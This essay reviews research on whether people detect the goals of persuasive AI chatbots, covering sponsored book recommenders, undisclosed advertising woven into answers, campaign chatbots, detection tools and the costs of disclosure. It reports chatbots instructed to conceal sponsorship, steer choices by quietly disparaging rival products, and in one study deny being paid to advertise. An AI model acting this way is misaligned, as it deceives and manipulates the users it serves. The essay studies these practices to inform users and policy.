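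Even allowing for these doubts, the results don't support the claim that most readers saw what was going on. Of every 100 readers, 34 more chose a sponsored book with the openly pushy chatbot than with the neutral one, and 22 of those using the pushy chatbot reported bias. Even if it swayed all 22, it must also have swayed at least 12 who reported nothing. The true number is probably higher, because readers who notice a push are presumably harder to sway. The same calculation is inconclusive for the covert chatbot, which added 14 sponsored choices per 100 readers, while about 15 reported bias. But 11 in 100 also reported bias with the neutral chatbot, so most of the covert chatbot's influence probably went unnoticed as well.

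### What readers did when they found out

Before learning about the sponsorship, each reader could keep the chosen book or take $1 instead. Depending on the version, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real interest, since readers who had only given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the money. Readers' ratings of how well the book suited them did not differ significantly either.

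The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The share of readers keeping their book fell significantly with all four chatbots, by 3.2 points with the neutral one and by about 5 points with each of the three persuading ones. The 1.2-point drop with the search page was not significant. With the openly pushy chatbot, 26 of the roughly 150 readers who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five readers switched the other way.

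After the explanation, readers who had seen the warning and the labels backed out about as often as readers who had seen neither. If they had already understood the labels, the explanation should have told them little new. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that a person can look at a disclosure and still not detect the persuasive goal. It isn't conclusive, because the explanation also presented the episode as manipulation, which may have put off readers who already knew about the sponsorship.

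The readers also did not care much which book they ended up with, so they had little reason to examine the advice. The books sold for between $3 and $10, but about two-thirds of readers preferred the offer of a single dollar, and almost everyone took $2 when the researchers offered it in a pilot. In the forewarning experiments that Wood and Quinn collected, people with a personal stake in a topic made the most use of a warning. A person choosing a laptop or a pension might well be more watchful, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only e-books, in a single session.

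### Why the motive does not come to mind

Readers missed the persuasion partly because much of it worked by making the unsponsored books less appealing. The researchers used three language models to label the tactics in about 1,200 conversations with the persuading chatbots, then looked for tactics that predicted the choice of a sponsored book. Caveats about unsponsored books were the best predictor. Readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated the two alike. Flat descriptions of unsponsored books came next, at 18.9 points, followed by tailoring the sponsored book to the reader's tastes, at 11.8.

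Praise for the sponsored book did not significantly predict choice. It may still have an effect, but the openly pushy chatbots used praise in nearly every conversation, which left few conversations without it for comparison. The other figures are also associations, since the models picked their tactics in response to what each reader said. But if playing down the alternatives accounts for most of the persuasion, few people would notice it. Shoppers are used to being skeptical of enthusiasm for a product, and much less used to asking why a rival got only one dull sentence. Checking facts would not have helped much either, because the chatbots rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted.

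People with time to look could spot the tactics. Two researchers who independently labelled the tactics in 75 of the book descriptions agreed closely (kappa = .87). The readers saw the same kind of text, but they were busy choosing a book.

Campbell and Kirmani (2000) had explained this difference for human salespeople a quarter of a century earlier, in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*. They proposed that customers use their persuasion knowledge only when they infer that the salesperson may be acting from a motive to persuade. Whether customers infer this depends on how accessible the motive is (how readily it comes to mind) and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

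In one set of experiments, a salesperson flattered a customer either before or after a purchase. The motive is easy to see before the purchase, when a compliment might help close the sale, but a compliment after the customer has paid looks more innocent. Some participants played the customer, who had to keep up a conversation and make a decision, while others only observed. When the motive was obvious, both groups used what they knew about persuasion to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the customers were less likely to do so, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

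A person using a shopping chatbot is usually in the position of the busy customer facing a motive that is hard to see. They are working out what to ask, reading the replies and comparing five books, and nothing on the screen mentions a sponsor. By contrast, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew that they were hearing from a campaign, and their average awareness of persuasion was above the middle of the scale even without a disclosure. The two experiments used different questions, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the pattern is what Campbell and Kirmani's account would predict. It also implies that detection will vary a good deal between kinds of agent, because people expect persuasion from a campaign but not from an assistant that usually helps with recipes and spreadsheets.

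### Beliefs about machines

Customers know that a human salesperson wants something from them, but many people are less sure that a machine can want anything. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar coined the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is more objective and less self-interested than a person. The assumption is reasonable for a pocket calculator, but it fails for a chatbot with a sponsor because the company that writes the chatbot's instructions has interests, even if the software has none.

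Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) found that when an offer was worse than people expected, they responded to it better if it came from an AI agent than from a human one. They responded better to the human when the offer was better than expected. The researchers' explanation is that people attribute weaker intentions to an AI, so it seems less greedy when the terms are bad and less generous when they are good. A seller with a poor offer therefore has a reason to have an AI deliver it, and the customer may notice the high price without asking who benefits.

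People also differ in what they believe about chatbots. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that users form a mental model of a chatbot that includes assumptions about what it knows, how it produces its answers and whose interests it serves. One user may take a reply for expert opinion while another takes it for a company script. Most experiments on AI persuasion don't measure these assumptions beforehand, so it is hard to say how common each is.

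Wardle and colleagues also examined conversations from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted by treating it as gullible. One told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth." These participants put the chatbot's disagreement down to naivety, not a hidden aim, even though it had instructions to change their minds. The article quotes only a few such remarks, chosen to illustrate this reaction, so they show that users can be suspicious of a chatbot and still miss its aim, but not how often this happens.

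### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice advertising in a chatbot they are using for something else. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and asked 179 people to use it for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. Participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some received ordinary answers, while for the rest the chatbot inferred their interests from the conversation and worked a suitable product into its replies. One group of those who were shown advertising also saw a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an advertisement. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on the older GPT-3.5.

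The chatbot mentioned products about eight times in an average conversation, and it listed the design tool Canva as a hobby in one teacher's cover letter. Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people in the advertising groups noticed that the chatbot had mentioned products or brands, but fewer recognised that these were advertisements. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it.

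Participants' comments about the brands show how they missed the motive. One noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot mentioned them "simply because they are popular and trustable sources." Another compared the chatbot to a summary of search results, which also feature popular products. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references and found the answers more credible because of them. These explanations are sensible. A language model does mention well-known brands more often, because they appear more often in its training text, so a user who sees a familiar name has an innocent explanation and no way to rule it out.

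A person who became suspicious could ask the chatbot, and roughly 18 participants asked it something about the advertising. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise. It said no, and the participant later complained that it had lied. Salvi and colleagues likewise instructed their openly pushy and covert chatbots to admit nothing.

With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements, and rated the labelled version lower than the unlabelled one. Each group had only about 30 people, so these comparisons are rough. GPT-3.5 was clumsier and less liked, and both models are now long out of date. Participants' opinions turned negative mostly after they were asked about products and advertising, when many called the practice manipulative or intrusive. They already knew enough to object, but the questions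 made them think about the motive.

These were laboratory chatbots, and the large companies say they do not advertise in this way. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' public documents as of May 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft placed labelled advertisements below the chatbot's answer, and Google placed them above, below or, in some markets, within its AI-written search summaries. Anthropic had promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising. Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of a system in which advertisers bid to put sponsored content into the text of an answer. The experiments therefore show what people would probably miss if companies or smaller operators did this, but they do not measure how often it happens.

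### Whether people can learn to notice

One reply is that people are new to AI persuasion and will learn to notice it, as Friestad and Wright's model would predict. Salvi and colleagues themselves think detection may rise as shopping with AI becomes common. Schools or public campaigns might speed this up.

Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, tried teaching persuasion literacy for voice assistants such as Alexa. They wrote two online lessons and tested them in separate studies that took about 25 minutes each. The first lesson explained why people respond to machines as if they were human and the risks of doing so. The second covered the design features that make assistants persuasive and how to resist them, with case studies in which students had to identify the tactic and the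 intention behind it. For example, an assistant may praise users and ask them questions to keep them talking, which can lead them to give away personal information. Thirty-six university students took the first lesson and 34 took the second, and they rated themselves on five-point scales before and afterwards.

Both lessons made students more aware that voice assistants may be trying to persuade them or sell to them. Their average awareness score rose from 2.75 to 3.21 with the first lesson and from 2.98 to 3.73 with the second. Trust in how assistants handle personal data fell in both groups. After the second lesson, students also felt better able to recognise persuasion (3.00 before, 3.44 after).

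Neither lesson made students feel better able to resist. After the second, their rating of their own resistance was unchanged at 3.29. After the first, their confidence that they could avoid being influenced fell from 3.42 to 3.00. Markus and colleagues suggest that this group realised how much influence an assistant can have but did not learn how to control it. If so, these students came to judge themselves more accurately, which may make them more careful but does not by itself protect them.

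The studies can't show whether such training works. They had no comparison group, most of the students were young women who seldom used voice assistants, and everyone answered the second questionnaire straight after a lesson that had told them what to think. The studies didn't test whether students would notice persuasion while talking to an assistant, and they didn't follow up weeks later. Campbell and Kirmani's work gives a reason to doubt that the knowledge would carry over. The lesson prompted the students to think about persuasion, but a person ordering cough medicine has their mind on the cough and gets no such prompt.

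Experience might work better than a lesson, but people learn from it only when they find out that they were wrong. Someone who buys a bad car from a charming dealer finds out when the repair bills arrive. A reader whom a chatbot has steered toward a decent novel may never have reason to regret the choice, and in Salvi and colleagues' data such readers were about as confident in their choice as other readers. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a system recommends a product when someone has intervened on the product's behalf, minus the probability that it would have done so without the intervention. Researchers can estimate both probabilities by randomising, but a user sees only one answer and never learns what the other would have been.

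Most participants in these experiments were familiar with AI. Three-quarters of Salvi and colleagues' readers used AI assistants at least a few times a week, although the researchers left it to later work to test whether AI literacy makes a difference. In Tang and colleagues' study, 173 of the 179 participants had used ChatGPT before, and this helped some of them notice the advertising. One found it "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that." But this cue works only if other chatbots don't weave advertising into their answers. If the practice spread, users would come to expect it and the motive would come to mind more easily, but they would also lose the contrast that gives a particular answer away. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. Meanwhile, the labelled boxes that companies now use may be teaching people that advertising in a chatbot appears outside the answer.

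Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, which draws on advice from Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, two researchers on the 2024 experiment, suggests three checks. Users should look for faint disclosure text, be wary of sudden changes of tone, and ask whether the product is well known, since an obscure brand is less likely to have come from the model's training data. These checks are sound but limited. A famous brand would pass the last one, and famous brands have the largest advertising budgets. None of the three would catch a chatbot that names no product and describes one kind of holiday more warmly than another.

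Software might detect persuasion that users miss. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this idea on conversations between 1,035 people and a chatbot adviser that in some versions had a hidden incentive. They ran several existing methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations and compared the results with how far each person's beliefs had moved. The detectors' results were only weakly related to belief change. One method's rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness correlated with belief shift at only 0.14, and its flag for manipulative strategies did not correlate at all. The detectors ran on GPT-4o, and current models may do better. But a tool that warns about manipulative wording would do little to help the readers in the book experiments, where some of the most effective sentences were mild reservations about a rival novel.

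## The view that detection has costs of its own

A third view is that the good recommendations wary users reject deserve as much attention as the influence they avoid. People who have caught one agent pushing a hidden goal may distrust agents that have no hidden goal, or dismiss an agent that is arguing for something true. If users punish operators who admit to a goal, other operators may not disclose theirs.

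Most of the evidence is about trust and opinions, and little of it measures what users lose, so it supports the claim about honest operators better than the claim about users.

### How people judge campaigns that use chatbots

A few months before their experiment with a working campaign chatbot, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied how people react to the prospect of talking to one. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), they surveyed 1,800 people in the United Kingdom in February and 1,800 in the United States in March. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined that a campaign on the other side had contacted them.

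In the descriptions, the researchers randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot made contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In the informing versions, the campaigner or chatbot explained the campaign's positions, answered questions and left the participant to decide what to do with the information. In the persuading versions, it tried to change the participant's opinion with "persuasion techniques" and adapted its arguments to what the participant said. About 450 people in each country read each of the four descriptions. They did not talk to a campaigner or chatbot, so they were rating an encounter they had only imagined.

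The table gives the average difference that each change made on seven-point scales ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (n.s.) | −0.23 | +0.02 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Threat to my freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
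| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Plans to avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Harsh view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the effect of persuasive intent the "persuasion penalty" and the effect of using AI the "AI penalty." The largest difference was in perceived threat to freedom, which rose by about half a standard deviation when the aim was to persuade. Most of the other differences were between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

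The two penalties seem to have different causes. Persuasive intent increased people's sense that their freedom was under threat far more than the use of AI did, as reactance theory would predict. The use of AI did more to make people agree that "this kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate", although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They suggest that people expect campaigners to have convictions and to be socially accountable for what they say, and that a machine meets neither expectation. If so, an operator cannot avoid the AI penalty by making its chatbot polite and giving it a modest aim.

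In the UK, using AI worsened people's view of the organisation more when the aim was only to inform (by about 0.63 points) than when it was to persuade (about 0.33). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted the opposite, reasoning that AI would make persuasion feel more calculated. Four of the six British ratings went against this prediction, and none of the American ones showed a significant difference either way. The most likely explanation is that people who already dislike a persuader have less goodwill to lose. Chatbots used to persuade still received the worst ratings overall.

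The researchers conclude that the groups with the most legitimate outreach may have the most to lose by automating it, including nonpartisan groups that use chatbots to inform voters. This goes somewhat beyond their data, because every participant imagined a campaign that opposed their own view on an issue they cared about. People might respond more favorably to a neutral ballot guide.

AI made no difference to people's willingness to take part, and persuasive intent reduced it only slightly, perhaps because few people wanted to talk to an opposing campaign in the first place. A campaign that counted only replies would therefore miss the damage to its reputation. Some people may even prefer a machine, since British participants who tend to avoid political conversations responded comparatively well to the chatbot when they rated their willingness to take part. The AI penalty was larger among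 people who see AI as dangerous, especially in their plans to avoid campaigns and their views of the organisation.

The descriptions may have inflated the persuasion penalty. The persuading version mentioned techniques for making messages "more convincing", while the informing version included a promise to leave the decision to the participant. A campaigner who only hoped to win someone's support would fit neither description. People may also expect chatbots to be worse than they find them in use. The average acceptability rating here was about 3.6, below the midpoint. In the later experiment, people who had talked to the campaign chatbot rated its approach slightly above the midpoint, even after reading its instructions. The samples and topics differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

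### Suspicion that spreads to honest sources

One operator's deception may also make users distrust honest operators. *The Defensive Consumer* (Darke and Ritchie, 2007) reported a series of studies in which people who had experienced a deceptive advertisement became distrustful of later ones. The distrust extended to other advertisers, regions, kinds of product and types of claim, and it hurt even advertisers with superior products. According to Darke and Ritchie, the deception brought to mind negative stereotypes of advertising and marketing as a whole, which people then applied to the advertisements they saw next. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007), a university news article on the research, reports that the effect extended to advertisements people saw 24 hours later.

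Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that when products failed to live up to misleading claims, people's distrust similarly spread to unrelated products and companies.

Users may well generalise in the same way about chatbots, since many of them look and sound alike and people talk about "AI" as one thing. Smith and colleagues measured a drop in general trust in AI assistants, which may be an example. But Darke and Ritchie studied people who had been deceived. Someone who is told at the start that a chatbot works for a publisher has learned about its interest but has not been deceived, so the resulting distrust may spread less.

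People can also become suspicious on thin evidence. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, asked 129 students to list either their hopes or their duties. Thinking about duties tends to make people cautious and alert to what could go wrong. The students then read an advertisement for a digital camera called Calan and rated the brand on a seven-point scale. All the versions said that consumers in a study had rated Calan's pictures above those of its competition, but they differed in how they said it:

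- When the study came from the magazine *Consumer Reports* and the advertisement named Canon and Kodak as the competition, the two groups gave almost the same rating (4.33 after listing hopes, 4.30 after listing duties).
- When the study came from the same magazine but the competition was only "the leading brand", the students who had listed hopes gave 4.41 and those who had listed duties gave 3.23.
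- When Calan had run the study itself and the competition was again "the leading brand", both groups rated the camera poorly (2.89 and 3.21), with no significant difference between them.

The cautious students had about as many thoughts about the advertisement as the others and felt no more involved in it. But with the ambiguous version, more of their thoughts were suspicious, such as wondering which brand the advertiser meant.

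In a second experiment, all 82 students saw the ambiguous version. Some had first read a news article, unrelated to cameras or advertising, about a chief executive who invented financial figures to show a profit. Among students who had listed hopes, the article cut the average rating of the camera from 3.55 to 2.42, about the same as the ratings from cautious students. A news story about one company's hidden chatbot advertising could plausibly have the same effect on how people read another company's chatbot. Chatbot answers are full of small ambiguities, such as why one hotel was mentioned before another.

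The suspicious students in these experiments may have been right, since an advertiser who leaves out a rival's name could be hiding something. The results also give less reason to worry about over-suspicion, because cautious students accepted the specific, independently sourced claim as readily as anyone else. An honest agent could perhaps avoid suspicion by naming its sources and the alternatives it compared.

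Ray describes a study of flattery by Main, Dahl and Darke in which 102 people bought sunglasses from a kiosk. The clerks flattered some customers before the purchase and others after it, and only chatted with the rest. Darke concluded that people assume the worst even when a clerk has no obvious reason to flatter them. Campbell and Kirmani had found that busy customers often overlook a salesperson's motive, so a shopper who suspects an innocent compliment could still miss a real sales tactic when busy. Some of Salvi and colleagues' readers likewise reported bias in an ordinary search page, but did little better than chance at naming the books it favoured.

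Some users are already wary of hidden advertising in chatbots. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, surveyed 48 people in April 2025 and found that 64.6% considered advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable, while only 4.2% considered them acceptable. In written comments, more than a third mentioned trust and objectivity, and some worried about advertisements they would not notice. The sample is far too small to represent users in general. Still, the worry about hidden advertisements is hard for an honest chatbot to relieve. If nobody is paying for its recommendations, it will say so when a user asks, but the chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment gave the same answer while it was advertising.

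### What candour costs

An operator could respond to such suspicion by disclosing everything at the outset, but research on people who admit to using AI suggests that it may lose some trust by doing so. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

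Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. It also fell among participants who used AI often. It fell most when someone else revealed the use of AI.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann tested whether disclosing AI use lowers trust because people see it as a departure from normal practice and then infer that the person is less committed to the work and less authentic. In the main experiment, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a notice from its managing director dismissing a colleague. Those who learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than the others did, with average ratings of 2.38 and 2.81, a gap of just under half a standard deviation. The ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity were consistent with the proposed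 sequence. The loss of trust might be smaller for routine letters, since a dismissal notice is a sensitive thing to draft with AI.

These findings apply only partly to AI agents. A professor who hands grading to a machine may seem lazy, but people expect a shopping chatbot to be automated. Disclosure also has to tell people something new to have an effect. Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that a sales bot lost sales when it identified itself as a bot, at a time when customers may have been less likely to guess. The AI label in the campaign experiment of 2026 told people almost nothing new, and it did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The AI penalty in the survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch does not contradict this, because it compares a chatbot with a human campaigner. The penalty is for using AI, so a chatbot that everyone recognises as one will face it with or without a label.

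For today's chatbots, then, candour about identity is probably cheap, while candour about intent can be expensive, as it was for the campaign chatbot.

The loss of trust also depends on the form of the disclosure. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and concluded that not every disclosure reduces trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed disclosure, and most of those who preferred one line still wanted to be able to look up the details. People may therefore ask for information that makes them trust the source less, and they would not necessarily be better off without it.

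### When hiding the goal pays

The candour penalty matters beyond the individual operator because it may give competitors a reason to conceal. Suppose that two shops run the same sponsored chatbot. One shop plainly discloses the chatbot's goal and loses a share *c* of the extra sales that the chatbot would otherwise bring in. The other hides the goal and keeps all those sales unless somebody exposes it. Let *p* be the probability of exposure and *L* the cost of exposure, as a multiple of the same extra sales, with lost customers and fines included. Hiding the goal is then more profitable whenever

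*p* × *L* < *c*.

If disclosure halves the chatbot's effect, as it did in the campaign experiment, then *c* is 0.5. If one hidden goal in 20 is exposed, disclosure is more profitable only if exposure costs more than ten times what the chatbot earns. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that exposure costs more than a voluntary admission, but not how much more. The probability of exposure also looks low. Few readers in the book experiments noticed the covert chatbot, and a reader's private suspicion falls far short of public exposure.

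When somebody exposes the honest shop's rival, customers may become suspicious of both, so some of the damage from the rival's deception falls on the honest shop, which has already been hurt by its own disclosure. If this goes on, the honest shop may copy its rival or give up on sponsored chatbots, and more of those that remain will have hidden goals. Schilke and Reimann give a similar warning about workplaces, where a loss of trust after disclosure can encourage concealment and penalise the people who follow the rules. An article on a University of Arizona site describes a similar choice for individuals, who can disclose and risk a backlash or stay silent and risk losing even more trust later.

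This argument is inferred from experiments on individuals, and none of these researchers observed a market in which honest agents lost out. The step about sponsors' incentive to conceal is also weaker than it looks. In the book experiments, the labelled chatbot steered more readers to sponsored books than the covert one did, so a sponsor would have done better to accept the labels. Sponsors have a strong incentive to conceal only when disclosure changes what people do. They may object little to a rule requiring a small "Sponsored" mark, but much more to one requiring them to reveal how the chatbot argues.

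Another reply is that penalties are useful, because organisations will manipulate people less if they expect the public to punish it. The persuasion penalty could work this way, since it falls more heavily on organisations that set out to persuade than on those that only inform. The AI penalty is a weaker deterrent. It is at least as large for a chatbot that informs as for one that persuades, so it gives operators no reason to prefer honest information over pressure. Neither penalty affects a sponsor nobody has noticed. Public disapproval would deter abuse better if people could tell which organisations deserved it.

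### Persuasion that people accept

Recognising a tactic does not always reduce trust in the seller. In four studies reported in *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) found that drawing on persuasion knowledge can make people find a message more credible. If the seller uses a tactic that people regard as credible, thinking about the tactic can improve their opinion of both the seller and the product. Isaac and Grayson argue that Friestad and Wright's model always allowed for this, since people know which tactics to trust as well as which to doubt.

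Kellogg Insight (2017) describes one of the experiments, in which people viewed an advertisement for headphones. Beforehand, the researchers asked one group to consider why a company might choose a particular advertising approach, and another to think about what they look for in headphones. The credible version quoted positive reviews from industry experts. A shopper who thinks about this tactic may reason that a company with bad headphones would have had trouble finding such reviews. Credible tactics also seem to be common. Schonbrun reports a survey of 400 people in which 13 of 20 familiar advertising tactics drew favourable responses.

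Isaac and Grayson also argue in *Priming skepticism* that many experiments on persuasion knowledge bring it to mind with material that dwells on manipulation, so participants consider only the sceptical side of what they know. This criticism applies to Kirmani and Zhu's article about fraud, and perhaps to the disclosures that Smith and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used. Those disclosures accurately described agents that deserved some distrust, so they are a poor guide to how users would react to a sponsored agent that disclosed its sponsor and then argued fairly.

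Isaac and Grayson's results suggest that such an agent might lose little, or even gain, but they do not establish this, because their participants thought about a tactic and did not learn of a hidden interest. A direct test would compare a chatbot that openly promotes one product, cites independent reviews and fully describes competing products with the same chatbot without the disclosure. If the chatbot did no worse with the disclosure, *c* would be close to zero for honest persuaders, and mostly dishonest ones would have an incentive to conceal.

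The lesson for users is to judge particular tactics rather than reject all persuasion. An LSE blog post about training people to detect deceptive advertising similarly recommends an open and impartial scepticism aimed at finding out what is true.

### Persuasion in a good cause

Whether lost influence counts as a cost depends on what the agent was arguing for. It was not a cost when Smith and colleagues' harmful adviser became less persuasive. The survey ratings of campaign chatbots are not clearly evidence of harm either, because people who think machines should not canvass voters may just be stating how they want politics to work.

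Conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories are a harder case. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that talking to an AI weakened such beliefs and that the effect lasted. Participants did not choose the chatbot's goal, and many would presumably have rejected it if asked beforehand. Yet people who give up a false belief are usually better off, and so are the people it might have led them to accuse or avoid.

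Boissin and colleagues' result suggests that knowing the chatbot is an AI does not spoil its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Knowing its aim might, because the campaign chatbot lost influence once people had read its instructions, even though it argued from facts. If a chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories lost influence in the same way, many people would stay more attached to a false belief than they otherwise would have. Perceived partisanship is another risk. In the research on correcting misinformation, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite a 2026 paper by DiGiuseppe and Robison, which reports that AI persuades people less when they perceive it as politically biased. Anyone who wanted to protect a conspiracy theory could therefore attack the chatbot's motives without answering its evidence.

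This is not a good reason to hide the aim. Costello and a different group of colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A person in such a conversation may find it hard to tell whether the chatbot is correcting a false belief or promoting one. The suspicion that leads people to dismiss accurate corrections would also protect them from false claims. Concealment would also expose chatbots that correct false beliefs to the larger loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann found when someone else makes the disclosure, and people who already suspect a cover-up would be right that the chatbot's aim had been hidden.

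## How much influence survives once the goal is known

Telling people an AI agent's goal nearly removed the influence of the harmful adviser built by Smith and colleagues. It halved the influence of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot and barely changed that of the openly pushy shopping chatbot tested by Salvi and colleagues.

One way to compare these results is to divide the influence that remained after disclosure by the influence without it. For the books, only choices beyond the 20% expected by chance should count as influence. Without labels, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book, or 41.2 points above chance, compared with 55.5% with labels, or 35.5 points above chance.

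| Agent | What users learned | Influence without disclosure | Influence with disclosure | Share surviving | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful adviser | Its tactics and hidden incentives, reply by reply | 15.3 | 3.3 | 22% | −6% to 48% |
| Campaign chatbot | Its goal, its method and its order to conceal the goal | 12.6 | 6.3 | 50% | 27% to 65% |
| Shopping chatbot | That it would promote some books, and which ones | 41.2 | 35.5 | 86% | 63% to 109% |

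The ranges in the last column come from each experiment's 95% confidence interval for the effect of disclosure. They ignore uncertainty in the influence without disclosure, so the true ranges are somewhat wider. A share below zero would mean that people moved away from the agent's goal, and a share above 100% would mean that disclosure made the agent more persuasive. The drop in the book experiments was not statistically significant. The adviser's range overlaps with the campaign chatbot's, which just overlaps with the shopping chatbot's, so only the gap between the adviser and the shopping chatbot is clear.

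### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Two of the experiments measured ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The third counted choices, which can stay the same even when opinions change a lot. Suppose a reader would rate the sponsored book at 55 and a rival at 60 without any persuasion. The chatbot's pitch raises her rating of the sponsored book to 80. She then learns about the sponsorship and discards half of that increase, which lowers her rating to 67.5, but she still chooses the sponsored book. If she had rated the rival at 70, discarding half of the increase would have reversed her choice, and the disclosure would have seemed to protect her completely. The books experiment did not record ratings of every book before and after the conversation, so the 86% could correspond to a much larger or smaller change in what readers thought.

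The experiments also measure influence against different baselines. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so they knew how often people would choose a sponsored book by chance. The other two experiments compared each person's ratings before and after the conversation, without a group that talked to an impartial chatbot. The lack of such a group matters most for the harmful adviser, because Smith and colleagues offered people the topics on which their belief and confidence had been lowest. Ratings selected for being low tend to rise a little when people give them again, since some were low by chance. If this effect accounted for three points of the shift in each group, the adviser's real influence was 12.3 points without the flags and 0.3 with them, so only about 2% survived, though the difference between the groups would still be 12 points.

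The figure of about a fifth of the influence remaining is also only an average, and individuals varied widely around it. Among people who saw the flags, the average shift was 3.3 points and the standard deviation was 22.6, so some must have moved a long way toward the adviser's position and others a long way from it.

### A simple model

Disclosure can fail because people don't take it in, or because they take it in and are persuaded anyway. A simple model separates these:

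surviving influence = 1 − (share who detect the goal × reduction among them).

With the unlabelled, openly pushy shopping chatbot, 22.3% of readers reported bias. If noticing halves the chatbot's influence on a reader, the chatbot keeps 1 − (0.223 × 0.5), or about 89%, of the influence it would have had if nobody had noticed. The halving is an assumption borrowed from the campaign experiment, and nobody measured it for books.

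The labels raised the share of readers who reported bias to 39.9%. On the same assumption, the model predicts that this would reduce the remaining influence from 89% to about 80% and cut the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by about 4 percentage points. The actual drop was 5.7 points. Even if noticing had made readers completely immune, the predicted drop would have been only about 9 points, which is also within the confidence interval.

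The weak effect of the labels is therefore what one would expect if they helped relatively few readers notice the persuasion. It does not show that readers who noticed it were persuaded as much as the rest. The experiment was also too small to settle the matter, since reliably detecting a 4-point drop would take about 2,300 readers in each version and Salvi and colleagues had about 400.

Among the 79% of people who remembered the campaign chatbot's instructions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of 8.6 points, about two-thirds of the shift in the group that saw only an AI label. Multiplying 79% by two-thirds gives the overall reduction of about half, but this does not test the model, because the researchers derived the 8.6 points by much the same arithmetic. Their method also assumes that the card had no effect on people who later failed to recall it. If some of them used the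 information and then forgot where it came from, 8.6 points is too high. Using two-thirds instead of a half for the books lowers the surviving share only from 89% to 85%.

The harmful adviser is different because its users could hardly miss the disclosure, which began with a notice and a short tutorial. If all of them detected the goal, the adviser's influence fell by 78% among users who detected it. A single figure for how much noticing helps may not fit every setting.

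Another assumption in the model is that people who notice would otherwise have been as easy to persuade as everyone else, which is probably false. If the 22.3% who notice would have moved only half as far as other readers even without noticing, they account for about an eighth of the total influence, and halving their share leaves 94% of the total. Detection is also all or nothing in the model, although the campaign experiment suggests that a vague awareness of persuasion reduces influence much less than a clear view of the goal.

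### What it takes to correct a judgement

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke asked when people can undo an unwanted influence. They defined "mental contamination" as an unwanted judgement, feeling or behaviour that results from mental processes a person is unaware of or cannot control. To correct a contaminated judgement, a person must be aware of the influence, be motivated to remove it, know the direction and size of the bias, and be able to adjust their response. Someone who misjudges the size of the bias will correct too little or too much.

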